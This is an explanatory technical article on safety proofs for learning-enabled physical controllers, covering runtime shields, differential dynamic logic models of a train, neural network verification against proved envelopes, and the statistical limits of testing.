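# Probabilistic safety proofs for controllers with learned components

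## What an end-to-end probabilistic guarantee claims

A probabilistic safety proof is a mathematical argument that the probability of a machine leaving stated limits is at most some small bound. Researchers in programming languages and theorem proving write such proofs for learning-enabled agents, which are systems that act in the physical world and whose decisions or perception depend partly on a component trained from data. Examples are a train whose driving policy comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle in a camera image.

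Two recent frameworks build proofs of this kind for whole systems. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places a learned controller behind a shield, a runtime mechanism that replaces any action outside a range proved safe in advance. The shield also estimates unknown physical quantities from noisy measurements, and the permitted range widens as the estimates improve. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) splits a system into components and gives each one a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. It then combines proofs, simulation tests and outside assumptions about the components into one probability for the whole system.

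### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers check conventional safety-critical software against a specification. A neural network usually has no specification beyond its training data, and it is too large for most methods of analysis. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimate that one family of verification techniques can handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, when networks in real use already had millions. They add that failures of neural networks are easy to find, so it is unreasonable to expect a given network to have none.

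Testing avoids the problem of size, because a tester can run the system without looking inside it, but it requires many runs. Suppose each run fails with some unknown probability, and a tester wants to show that this probability is below one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. If it were exactly 10⁻⁷, the chance that n independent runs all pass would be (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ. That chance drops to one in a thousand only when n reaches about 69 million.

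Simulation does not come close to this. In one case study, Vin and colleagues tested a simulated drone as a single unit for eight hours. Allowing the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, they could show that at least 99.61% of runs met the specification. The failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.39%, about 39,000 times too high. If every run had passed, that result would have required about 1,770 runs. At that pace, the 69 million runs needed would take roughly 36 years.

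The problem is older than machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for any life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's history of failures and repairs, do not solve the problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Learned components make the problem worse because developers retrain them often.

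A partial answer is to have some confidence in the system before testing begins. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an airliner type that may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over its lifetime after perhaps a thousand test flights. The test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they may support one for a small fleet's first six months. If that fleet has no failures, its record then supports a prediction for the next six months of a larger fleet. The calculation needs a prior probability that the software has no faults, which has to come from assurance work other than flying. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a similar calculation for road vehicles, in which relatively high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. Such confidence is hard to justify for a neural network alone, because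 people find its failures so easily. A proof about the system around the network is a more plausible source.

### Interactive theorem provers

An interactive theorem prover is software in which a person builds a formal proof and a small program checks every step. The person writes the definitions, the theorem and the main ideas of the proof in a formal language, and the software often fills in routine steps. The checking program rejects any invalid step, whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model wrote it.

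For some kinds of formula, no algorithm can settle every case, so when automatic tools fail, a person has to supply the proof. Vin and colleagues ran into this problem even with a simplified emergency braking system, whose safety argument mixes arithmetic on real numbers with rounding up and down.

Four provers matter for learning-enabled agents:

- KeYmaera X checks proofs in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that mix discrete control decisions with differential equations, and Feng and colleagues use it for their shields.
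- Lean is a general-purpose prover and programming language, and ScenicProver sends its formal proofs to version 4 of it.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, is a general-purpose prover in which Daggitt (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, verified a model of a medical device with a neural controller over an unlimited time horizon.
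- Isabelle is another general-purpose prover, and Daggitt used its most common variant, Isabelle/HOL, for a generic safety proof of a system with a neural network controller.

Automated methods from around 2021 also compute failure probabilities for a neural controller. They over-approximate the outputs of one particular network and analyse them together with a probabilistic model of the motion. The work on shields instead uses a theorem prover to prove safety for any controller behind the shield.

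### What "end-to-end" covers

A guarantee is end-to-end when its conclusion is about the physical behaviour of the whole system and its proof accounts for every stage that leads to that behaviour: sensing, statistical estimation from the sensor readings, the learned component, the control decision and the physics.

One example from Feng and colleagues, a train on a track of unknown slope, contains all five. The train must stop before a fixed point. A sensor gives noisy readings of the slope's effect, and an estimator turns them into an upper limit on the downhill pull. A learned controller then outputs "accelerate" or "brake", and a rule checks whether enough track remains to accelerate now and still stop later. Finally, the train moves according to its equations of motion. The end-to-end claim is that the train never passes the stopping point.

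Narrower claims about the same train are easier to prove but leave gaps. A proof of the braking rule is of little use if the estimated slope is too gentle, and an accurate slope estimate does not by itself ensure that the train stops where it should. Some verification tools can certify that small changes in a network's input never change its output, but this does not directly establish where the train stops. Bensalem and colleagues likewise distinguish between analysing an AI component and analysing the system, and warn that component analysis can miss risks that arise when components interact.

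An argument can account for a stage without analysing it in detail. The shield covers the learned controller because the proof holds for any output of the controller. In ScenicProver, simulation tests can cover a learned component that nobody knows how to prove correct. Both cases still rely on assumptions, for instance about maximum braking force or sensor accuracy, which appear as hypotheses of the final claim.

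### First form: safe with probability at least 1 − ε

The guarantee of Feng and colleagues relies on a distinction between nondeterminism and probability. A probabilistic model attaches a weight to each possible event, whereas a nondeterministic model only lists the possibilities, so a proof has to cover every one. In their simplest train model, the controller may always brake, and it may accelerate when enough track remains. The next control cycle begins after any delay of up to T seconds. The model does not specify how often the controller accelerates or how long the delay usually is. The proof therefore covers a controller that picks the most dangerous permitted option every time, and it does not depend on what a learned controller has learned. This makes the proof conservative, because it cannot use the fact that some bad sequence of events hardly ever occurs.

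For a learning-enabled agent behind such a shield, the guarantee reads:

P(every state of the run is safe) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number that the designer chooses beforehand. The statement holds for every agent and every environment that fits the model, provided the run starts in a state that meets the proof's conditions. The only randomness in the bound comes from measurement noise. The real environment may also behave randomly, but whether it fits the model depends only on which movements are possible, not on how often they occur, so the bound covers the worst-case physics that the model allows.

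The proof rules out unsafe states as long as the shield's estimates are true bounds on the unknown quantities. ε limits the probability that unlucky noise ever produces a false bound, such as a slope estimate that is too gentle, regardless of how long the run lasts. In three of their four case studies, Feng and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ per episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and in the fourth they set it to 10⁻³ for the whole of training.

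### Second form: safe with probability p, at confidence c

Vin and colleagues put chance in the surroundings as well. Their users describe an environment in Scenic, a programming language for probability distributions over situations. Such a description might cover the weather, the width of the car in front and the strength of the wind. One execution of the program and the simulator gives one run, always of finite length. The guarantee reads:

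P(a run from this distribution is safe) ≥ p, with confidence c

A regulator might require that a car keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead in a given percentage of cases and with a given confidence. The percentage and the confidence are separate requirements. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know what share of the matches in a very large crate will light. She strikes 100 of them at random, and all 100 light. She can then state with 95% confidence that at least 97% of the matches in the crate are good, and with 99.9% confidence that at least 93.3% are. If she strikes 1,000 and all of them light, she can state with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% are good.

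Here p is the share of good matches in the crate, and the confidence, c, measures how reliable her method is. If many shopkeepers tested crates this way, at least 95% of them would announce a figure that is true of their crate. The others would announce a false one and have no way of noticing. Confidence is therefore not the probability that this particular crate is good.

The definition in ScenicProver has the same form. A verification procedure takes a distribution of runs and a confidence c, and returns a number p. The procedure is sound if, over many repetitions, p is no greater than the true probability of a safe run in at least a fraction c of them. A formal proof is a special case. If the checker accepts a proof that a contract holds on every run, the procedure returns p = 1 for any distribution.

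The first form has no c because ε is calculated from an assumed distribution of the noise rather than estimated from trials. Bensalem and colleagues call a guarantee "probabilistic" if it promises the absence of failures with a certain probability, and "statistical" if it bounds the error rate and the bound itself holds only with high probability. They regarded the statistical kind as weaker, and wrote in 2023 that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees were missing. The shield gives a probabilistic guarantee for systems whose physics an expert can write down.

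An ε of 10⁻⁷ and the drone's 0.39% bound different risks, so the smaller number doesn't show that the first system is safer. The 10⁻⁷ bounds the probability of failure from noise if the physical model is right, while the 0.39% covers failures from any cause that the simulator can reproduce, at the frequencies in the scenario program.

### Independence and the union bound

Both forms combine many small uncertainties into one number, and two facts about probability do most of this work.

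Two random variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the other. For independent events, the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. Feng and colleagues assume that the noise in separate measurements is independent, which is why averaging helps. If the noise is also normally distributed, the average of 100 readings has a tenth of the spread of a single reading. A sensor that reads too low by the same amount every time breaks the independence assumption, and averaging does not remove its error.

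The union bound needs no independence. It states that the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

Adding the error probabilities never underestimates the chance of at least one error, because it counts an outcome twice when two errors happen together. If a shield makes ten estimates in a run and each is wrong with probability at most 10⁻⁸, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10⁻⁷. The bounds also add across runs, so the chance of any wrong estimate in 10,000 such training episodes is at most 10⁻³.

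ScenicProver combines guarantees about separate components into a bound on how often they all meet their contracts in the same run. Suppose the brakes meet their contract in at least 99% of runs and the perception system in at least 97%, each with 99.9% confidence. By the union bound, at least one of them fails in at most 1% + 3% of runs, so p = 96% for the pair. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.97 would be unjustified because the failures may not be independent. Heavy rain, for example, could cause both. The confidences can be multiplied because they concern the two test campaigns, and Vin and colleagues assume that all evidence comes from independent procedures. The chance that both reported bounds are true is therefore at least 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%.

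## Proving a safe range of actions around a learned component

The ε in a shield's guarantee covers only measurement noise. The rest comes from a non-probabilistic proof that a control envelope is safe. A control envelope is a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state, and the proof shows that the system stays safe whichever of them the controller picks.

Engineers can check a learned component's actions against the envelope while the system runs and override any that fall outside it, or they can prove before deployment that the component's actions always stay inside. Both methods start from the same kind of model.

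### The train model in differential dynamic logic

A model in dL is a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. Hybrid programs have seven constructs:

| Construct | Effect | Use in the train model |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x to the value of e | Applying the brakes |
| `x := *` | Sets x to any real number | None; a continuous throttle would need it |
| `?Q` | Continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run | Checking whether the train may accelerate |
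| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | Follows a differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true | Moving the train |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β | Choosing between braking and accelerating |
| `α ; β` | Runs α, then β | Control decision, then motion |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including zero | Control cycles |

The basic train model of Feng and colleagues leaves out the slope and the sensor:

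```
Init:   A > 0, B > 0, T > 0 and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl:   a := −B  ∪  (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
Plant:  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
Safe:   x ≤ e
```

The train is at position x with speed v, and it must not pass the point e. The controller, Ctrl, may brake at rate B at any time and may accelerate at rate A if the test succeeds. In Plant, the model of the physical system, position changes at rate v, speed changes at rate a, and t is a clock. The condition t ≤ T makes the controller run again after at most T seconds, and v ≥ 0 keeps a braking train from rolling backwards.

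The safety claim is a single formula:

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds after any number of rounds of Ctrl followed by Plant. The claim covers journeys of any length because the number of rounds has no limit. It also covers the moments between control decisions, because the motion in Plant may stop at any time up to T.

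### The invariant and the test for accelerating

No one can check infinitely many rounds one by one, so the proof uses an invariant. This is a condition that holds at the start, survives every control cycle and implies safety. For the train it is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

A train that brakes at rate B from speed v covers v²/(2B) before it stops. The invariant therefore means that the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. It holds at the start because Init contains it, and it implies x ≤ e because a braking distance is never negative. The remaining step is to show that one control cycle preserves it, whichever option the controller takes.

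Suppose the controller brakes. After t seconds the train is at x + vt − Bt²/2 and its speed is v − Bt. Its remaining braking distance is (v − Bt)²/(2B), which expands to v²/(2B) − vt + Bt²/2. Adding this to the train's position gives x + v²/(2B) again. The train moves forward by exactly the amount its braking distance shrinks, so the invariant still holds.

If the controller accelerates instead, the same sum after t seconds is

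x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B)

This grows with t, so the worst case is at the end of a full cycle, when t = T. Substituting T for t gives the expression in the controller's test, which checks whether the train could accelerate for a whole cycle, then brake, and still stop before e.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s, with A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s. If it brakes now, it needs 20²/4 = 100 m to stop. If it first accelerates for 1 s, it travels 20.5 m and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 21²/4 = 110.25 m to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if at least 130.75 m remain.

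With 120 m left, the train has to brake, but not to a standstill. Braking keeps the spare distance at 20 m, and accelerating requires less spare distance at lower speeds. After four seconds, the train is moving at 12 m/s with 56 m left. Accelerating now requires 54.75 m in total, so the test succeeds again.

A person can carry out this proof in KeYmaera X, where the main creative step is finding the invariant. The resulting formula holds for every speed, position and setting of A, B and T. Many other shielding methods compute a numerical table of safe actions in advance, or analyse each action at runtime. Feng and colleagues point out that the runtime methods mostly give guarantees only for a limited time ahead.

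### Overriding the learned component

To use this proof as a shield, the engineer needs a check that runs in a fraction of a control cycle. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive one automatically from the dL model. Their method produces a controller monitor, a formula that compares the state before a control decision with the state after it. The monitor is true only if the proved controller could have made the same change. With a plus sign marking values after the decision, the train's monitor is:

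x⁺ = x and v⁺ = v, and either a⁺ = −B, or a⁺ = A and x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first part is there because a controller can set the train's acceleration but can't directly set its position. The monitor contains only arithmetic and comparisons, so a computer can evaluate it almost instantly.

ModelPlex builds the monitor inside the theorem prover, together with a proof that the monitor is correct. An earlier version simplified the monitor's formula with unverified tools and then had to verify the result again. Some steps in the construction can make the formula stricter than necessary, so the monitor may reject a harmless action, but it never approves an action that the proved controller could not choose.

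When the monitor rejects an action, the system takes a fallback action that the envelope always permits. For the train, this is braking. If a network proposes to accelerate when the train is moving at 20 m/s with 120 m left, the monitor rejects the proposal and the train brakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the method from models to executable programs with verified monitors, which they tried on commodity robot hardware.

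**Some permitted action must always exist**, but the safety formula does not ensure this. A failed test discards the run, and the square brackets cover only the runs that remain. If every option fails its test, no runs remain and the formula is vacuously true. Suppose the train were allowed to brake only below 30 m/s. At 40 m/s with little track left, the model would have no runs and the safety formula would still be provable, but a real train would keep moving along the track.

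dL can express the missing condition with angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run of". The formula Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true, where Inv is the invariant, states that the controller always has some way to proceed. The train model meets this condition because its braking option has no test.

A safety proof can fail to cover the effects of a permitted action if the plant model has no matching motion. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a water tank whose controller may choose any flow from −1 litre per second up to the remaining room divided by the longest control cycle. With 3 litres of room and a ten-second cycle, it may add at most 0.3 litres per second. The model also requires the water level to stay at zero or above, so time cannot advance in the model if the controller chooses to drain an empty tank. A real controller can make that choice, but the proof covers no motion that follows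 it.

### Learning inside the envelope

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies the controller monitor during learning. In each control cycle, its method, Justified Speculative Control, tests every available action with the monitor and removes those that fail. The learner chooses among the rest, observes the result and updates its policy as usual. With 120 m left, a learner controlling a train could only brake. If the observed motion contradicts the physical model, the proof no longer applies, and the method also allows actions that fail the test.

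Their main theorem states that every state reached during learning is safe, provided the environment responds to each permitted action in a way the plant allows. It holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm, and it matters for machines that learn in the physical world, where early mistakes can do damage. The guarantee also covers the finished policy if the designer supplies a fallback known to be safe.

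Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a simple cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The learner used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for each combination of state and action. After training, they ran each policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable, 12,848 in all. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

| Outcome | With the monitor | Without the monitor |
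|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| Loses the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitor eliminated crashes, as the theorem predicts, and the number of starting states from which the car followed its leader steadily rose more than sixfold. But the car still lost its leader from 96% of starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner fell behind less often, but by their own figures it fell behind more often. This is consistent with the proof, since a car that keeps dropping back never hits its leader. An envelope rules out unsafe behaviour and leaves all other goals, including keeping up with the leader, to the learner.

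The experiment is weak evidence that a monitor speeds up learning. Without the monitor, the learner still crashed from 82% of starting states after 100,000 steps and had barely improved since step 1,000. A learner that could drive reasonably well would be a more informative comparison.

### Verifying the network itself

A network that always stays inside the envelope does not require a shield. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE to prove this for a particular network. It starts from a proved envelope and its invariant, and uses ModelPlex to obtain the controller monitor. It then turns these into a property of the network alone:

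for every input that satisfies the invariant, the network's output satisfies the monitor

For example, a network could read the train's position x and speed v and output an acceleration of either −2 or 1, with A, B and T as before. For every x and v with x + v²/4 ≤ e, the network may output 1 only if x + v + 0.5 + (v + 1)²/4 ≤ e. This property contains no differential equation and no time variable. A network verifier, a program that analyses all inputs in a region at once, searches for an input that violates the property.

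If no such input exists, the system is safe for an unlimited time. The train starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. The envelope permits the network's action there, and the dL proof shows that any permitted action preserves the invariant. The same reasoning applies to each later cycle. States outside the invariant do not matter, because the system never reaches them.

The envelope also lets the network pursue other goals, which not every specification does. In the illustrative car-following example in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025), the network must brake at full strength whenever the safe-distance condition holds. A network that meets this requirement offers no advantage over a one-line braking program, though Komendantskaya notes that a realistic case would be less trivial.

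**Curved constraints.** Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, while braking distances contain v². Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, for networks built from straight-line pieces. The most common type uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Mosaic works in four steps:

- It encloses each curved constraint between straight-line approximations.
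- It divides the input space into regions, each with its own linear question.
- It sends these questions to an existing network verifier.
- When the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is a single linear formula, and checks the original curved constraint there exactly.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the approximation. Without it, one of the aircraft networks described below would have failed verification even though it was safe. The division into regions also keeps the number of questions manageable. For one aircraft network, Mosaic produced about 19,000 questions, while simply expanding the logical formula could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations.

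**Cruise control.** Teuber and colleagues trained networks to follow a car at constant speed. The larger one had four layers of 64 ReLUs, and the verifier found unsafe outputs for about 3% of its inputs. Simulated runs from some of those states ended in crashes. The researchers then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. The retrained network was safe except at distances below 0.08, where they recommend a backup emergency braking controller. However, their comparison with other tools lists the retrained network as safe on 100% of the state space.

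The analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. They covered distances up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction, and the guarantee applies only while the cars stay within those ranges. The benchmark is more a test of the method than of a car, because its braking rate of 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

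**Aircraft collision avoidance.** Other researchers had built networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches, and an earlier project had used dL to prove a safe envelope for such advice. Teuber and colleagues combined the networks with that envelope and checked eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, all with the intruder in level flight. Each network had six layers of 45 neurons.

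Of the eight cases, the two in which the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe, and each took about 20 minutes to verify. The other six contained between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions, and listing them all took about four to five and a half hours per case. In one example, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reversed to a descent. Six seconds later, the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

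The two successful proofs do not cover the message "clear of conflict". In both cases, a partial search found unsafe advice when the intruder was climbing or descending.

**Airship steering.** A third network learned to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it completed an evaluation of 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with concrete violations. Both training and evaluation used gusts drawn at random with equal probability, so the sequences that lead to a crash rarely occurred. The dL proof covers every sequence of gusts within the model's limits, including rare ones.

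Tools that simulate the network and the physics together over a fixed period did much worse on cruise control. Only one of the four that Teuber and colleagues tried proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second on 0.009% of the states.

### From one specification to training and proof

An engineer who combines these tools often has to write the same requirement three times, for training, for the network verifier and for the theorem prover, and can check only informally that the three versions agree. The units also differ, since a proof about a car uses metres while the network receives numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

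Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call this the embedding gap and present a language for closing it. The engineer writes the requirement once, in physical units, along with the rescaling that the network uses. The Vehicle compiler translates it for each of the other tools. A complete safety argument then has three parts:

- A proof in Agda, another interactive theorem prover, shows that any controller that meets the requirement keeps the whole system safe.
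- The Vehicle compiler translates the requirement into an equivalent property of the network's rescaled inputs and outputs.
- Marabou, a network verifier, checks that property for the trained network.

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A sensor measures the car's sideways position to within 0.25 metres. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A small neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The claim is that the car never leaves the road.

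The network has to meet this requirement whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line:

−1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25

If the car keeps drifting as it did in the last step, the next reading will be about twice the current reading minus the previous one. The network must cancel this forecast to within 1.25 metres. Sensor errors can distort the forecast by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and a change in the wind can add 1 metre. The car's next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps it on the road. Sensor error can add 0.25 metres to the next reading, which is therefore within 3.25 metres, so the requirement applies again at the next step. Daggitt and colleagues proved the system's safety in Agda by induction over the time steps.

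For Marabou, the compiler converted the limits of ±3.25 metres into input values between 0.09375 and 0.90625, which an engineer never has to read. For training, it produced a function that measures how badly a network violates the requirement, so ordinary training methods can reduce the violation. This makes the network more likely to pass the check but does not guarantee that it will.

Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and acknowledge that a real car has more complicated physics and other goals. Vehicle also rejects requirements with nonlinear constraints because Marabou cannot handle them, so the train's test for accelerating, which contains v², would fail to compile. Komendantskaya argues that Vehicle needs to connect to more tools, including KeYmaera X for systems described by differential equations.

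### Cost, performance and retraining

Most of the work in overriding is proving the envelope. Once an expert has done that, the shield evaluates a short formula in each cycle, whatever the network's size. Verification also requires analysing the network, and in the worst case this work doubles with each additional ReLU. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands, but they check only small neighbourhoods around individual inputs, whereas checking a network against an envelope means covering every input that satisfies the invariant.

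Verification also requires a network whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as distance and speed. A network that steers directly from camera images would need a specification in terms of pixels, and Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle does not suit computer vision because the field lacks clear correctness criteria. A shield can override such a network if the shield gets the position and speed from a separate, reliable source.

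The comparison is less one-sided for performance. A shield can make an unsafe policy safe, but if the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions, the fallback will be in control much of the time. For example, a train that brakes and accelerates at the edge of its safe envelope is safe but uncomfortable. Training inside the envelope should reduce interventions, because the policy learns from the effects of having fewer options. A verified network needs no interventions, and its designers can study its real behaviour in advance.

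But few networks pass the check. Six of the eight aircraft cases and the airship failed, and the cruise control needed two more rounds of training and a backup brake. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. When a network fails, designers can use the list of unsafe regions to decide where to train it further or install a fallback. The final cruise control combined a proof for almost all states with an override for the rest.

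A shield's proof does not depend on the network, so developers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. The guarantee also holds during training. If developers verify the network itself instead, they lose the guarantee as soon as any of its weights change.

The envelope and the property derived from it remain valid, so a new check of the cruise control takes minutes. A full analysis of an unsafe aircraft network, by comparison, takes hours. To keep users from forgetting the new check, Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, and the Agda proof fails if the file no longer matches it.

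### Exact models and fixed error limits

None of these proofs contains a probability. Daggitt and colleagues describe the car's surroundings as stochastic, but their proof uses only the largest possible change in the wind and the largest possible sensor error. If the assumptions hold, the conclusion is certain.

The assumptions have to hold exactly, though. If the train's brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² and the model uses 2, a train at 20 m/s needs 105.3 m to stop, not 100 m. A controller that brakes at the last permitted moment would overshoot the stopping point by more than 5 m. The shield would not intervene, because it computes the braking distance from the same wrong number. A network that brakes this late would also pass verification. Both approaches also assume exact real arithmetic, which software only approximates.

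A designer can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic numbers. With B = 1.5 m/s², the model requires 133.3 m for the same stop, so a train with stronger brakes would start braking a third farther from the stopping point than necessary on every approach. The designer must also choose a pessimistic value for other unknown quantities, such as the slope of the track, unless the system can measure them while running.

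The proofs above can also account for measurement errors, but only if those errors have a fixed limit. In the car example, raising the largest sensor error from 0.25 to 0.3 metres raises the possible distortion of the forecast from 0.75 to 0.9 metres. The car could then reach 3.15 metres from the centre, beyond the edge of the road, so the proof fails. If a sensor's noise is normally distributed, its error has no fixed limit.

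## Safety models with unknown quantities

Assuming one pessimistic slope for a whole railway can make a train brake much earlier than necessary. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, a train brakes at 4 m/s², and the designer knows only that the slope never adds more than 3 m/s² to its acceleration. The guaranteed braking rate is therefore just 1 m/s², so the train may need up to 450 m to stop from 30 m/s. A fixed shield enforces that distance even on level track, where 112.5 m would be enough.

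Feng and colleagues avoid this with a shield specification language. An expert represents the unknown quantity as a symbol in the model and defines the control envelope in terms of bounds on that quantity. The safety proof treats the bounds as symbols too, so it covers every set of correct bounds. While the train runs, the shield inserts better values for the bounds as measurements arrive, without requiring a new proof.

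### A train with unknown brakes

In their first example, the learned controller commands an acceleration u anywhere between −B and A, and the train actually accelerates at θu + φ. Both θ and φ are unknown. Worn brakes, for example, would make θ less than 1, and a steady downhill slope would make φ positive. The specification has eleven parts, shown here with two abbreviations, w and b, to shorten the formulas:

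```
constant    A, B, T, σ
unknown     θ, φ
assume      A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, σ > 0, θ > 0
bound       θmin ≤ θ,  θmax ≥ θ,  φmax ≥ φ
controller  u := *;  ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A);
            ?(x + vT + wT²/2 + (v + wT)²/(2b) ≤ e)
plant       t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = θu + φ, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
safe        x ≤ e
invariant   b > 0 and x + v²/(2b) ≤ e
noise       η is normally distributed with mean 0 and spread σ
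observe     ω = θu + φ − η
infer       rules for computing θmin, θmax and φmax from ω

w = θmax·u + φmax        b = θmin·B − φmax
```

The `constant` line lists numbers the shield can read while running, and `unknown` lists those it has to estimate. `assume` records facts that hold throughout, such as θ > 0, which means that a stronger brake command always brakes harder. `bound` introduces the bound parameters, which are numbers the shield uses in place of the unknowns. Each comes with a claim that it lies above or below the true value.

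The `controller` may pick any command in the allowed range that passes the second test, which is the test from the basic train model with pessimistic values. Here w is the highest acceleration the command could produce, and b is the braking rate the train is sure to achieve. The `plant` uses the true θ and φ. The `safe` condition is unchanged, and the `invariant` again requires that the train can stop before e, now braking at rate b.

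The last three parts concern measurement. A sensor reads the actual acceleration with a random error, and the `infer` rules turn readings into new bounds that are correct with a chosen probability. The specification does not guarantee when readings will arrive. The proof holds even if none arrive, although the train then remains as cautious as at the start.

The next table shows how the envelope loosens for a train at 20 m/s with A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s:

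| Bounds | Guaranteed braking rate | Distance to stop | Distance needed to accelerate fully for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.8 to 1.2, φ at most 0.2 | 1.4 m/s² | 142.9 m | 184.3 m |
| θ from 0.95 to 1.05, φ at most 0.05 | 1.85 m/s² | 108.1 m | 140.9 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 exactly | 2 m/s² | 100 m | 130.75 m |

The shield needs usable bounds from the start. With θmin = 0.1 and φmax = 0.2, the guaranteed braking rate b is zero, the invariant is false in every state, and the proof does not apply.

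### What each part may mention

The language restricts which symbols can appear where. A bound is global if it concerns a fixed quantity, such as θ, and local if it concerns one that depends on the current state, such as the slope under the train.

| Part | Unknowns | Global bound parameters | Local bound parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plant | Yes | No | No |
| Safety condition | Yes | No | No |
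| Invariant | Yes | Yes | No |

The controller must not contain unknowns, because the shield has to evaluate the controller's tests at runtime and has no value for θ. Bound parameters must not appear in the plant, because a train's motion does not depend on estimates of its braking performance.

The safety condition may not mention them either, since the meaning of "safe" must not change as knowledge grows, but it may mention unknowns. In another case study, a robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position is unknown. The robot is safe if, whenever it is at the river, it is within 1 m of the centre of the bridge. If the bounds place the centre between 3 and 4.5 m along the bank, the controller may cross only between 3.5 and 4 m, which is within 1 m of every possible centre. If the bounds are more than 2 m apart, no crossing point meets this requirement, and the robot has to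 keep looking for the bridge.

The invariant has to stay true while the system moves. Global bounds can appear in it because θ doesn't change between measurements, but a local bound can become false as soon as the train moves.

### The four obligations on the invariant

From the specification, a compiler generates proof obligations, which are formulas that someone must prove for the guarantee to hold. The language places four requirements on the invariant:

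1. If the assumptions, the global bounds and the invariant hold, the system is safe.
2. If the assumptions, all the bounds and the invariant hold, the invariant still holds after any run of the controller followed by the plant.
3. Under the same conditions, the controller permits at least one action.
4. Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.

The first three match the conditions for a fixed model, except that they also assume the bounds are correct. The formulas still contain no probabilities.

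The train specification above follows the published version and contains a mistake that the second obligation would catch. The test uses θmax·u as the highest acceleration that a command can cause. This is correct when u is positive, but when u is negative, the highest acceleration comes from θmin, because braking is then weakest. For example, if the train in the first row of the table has exactly 142.9 m left and the command is u = −1.5, the test uses an acceleration of −1.6 m/s², calculates that the train needs 140.1 m, and permits the command. But if θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.2, the train slows at only 1 m/s² during that cycle and overshoots by 5.6 m, even with full braking afterwards.

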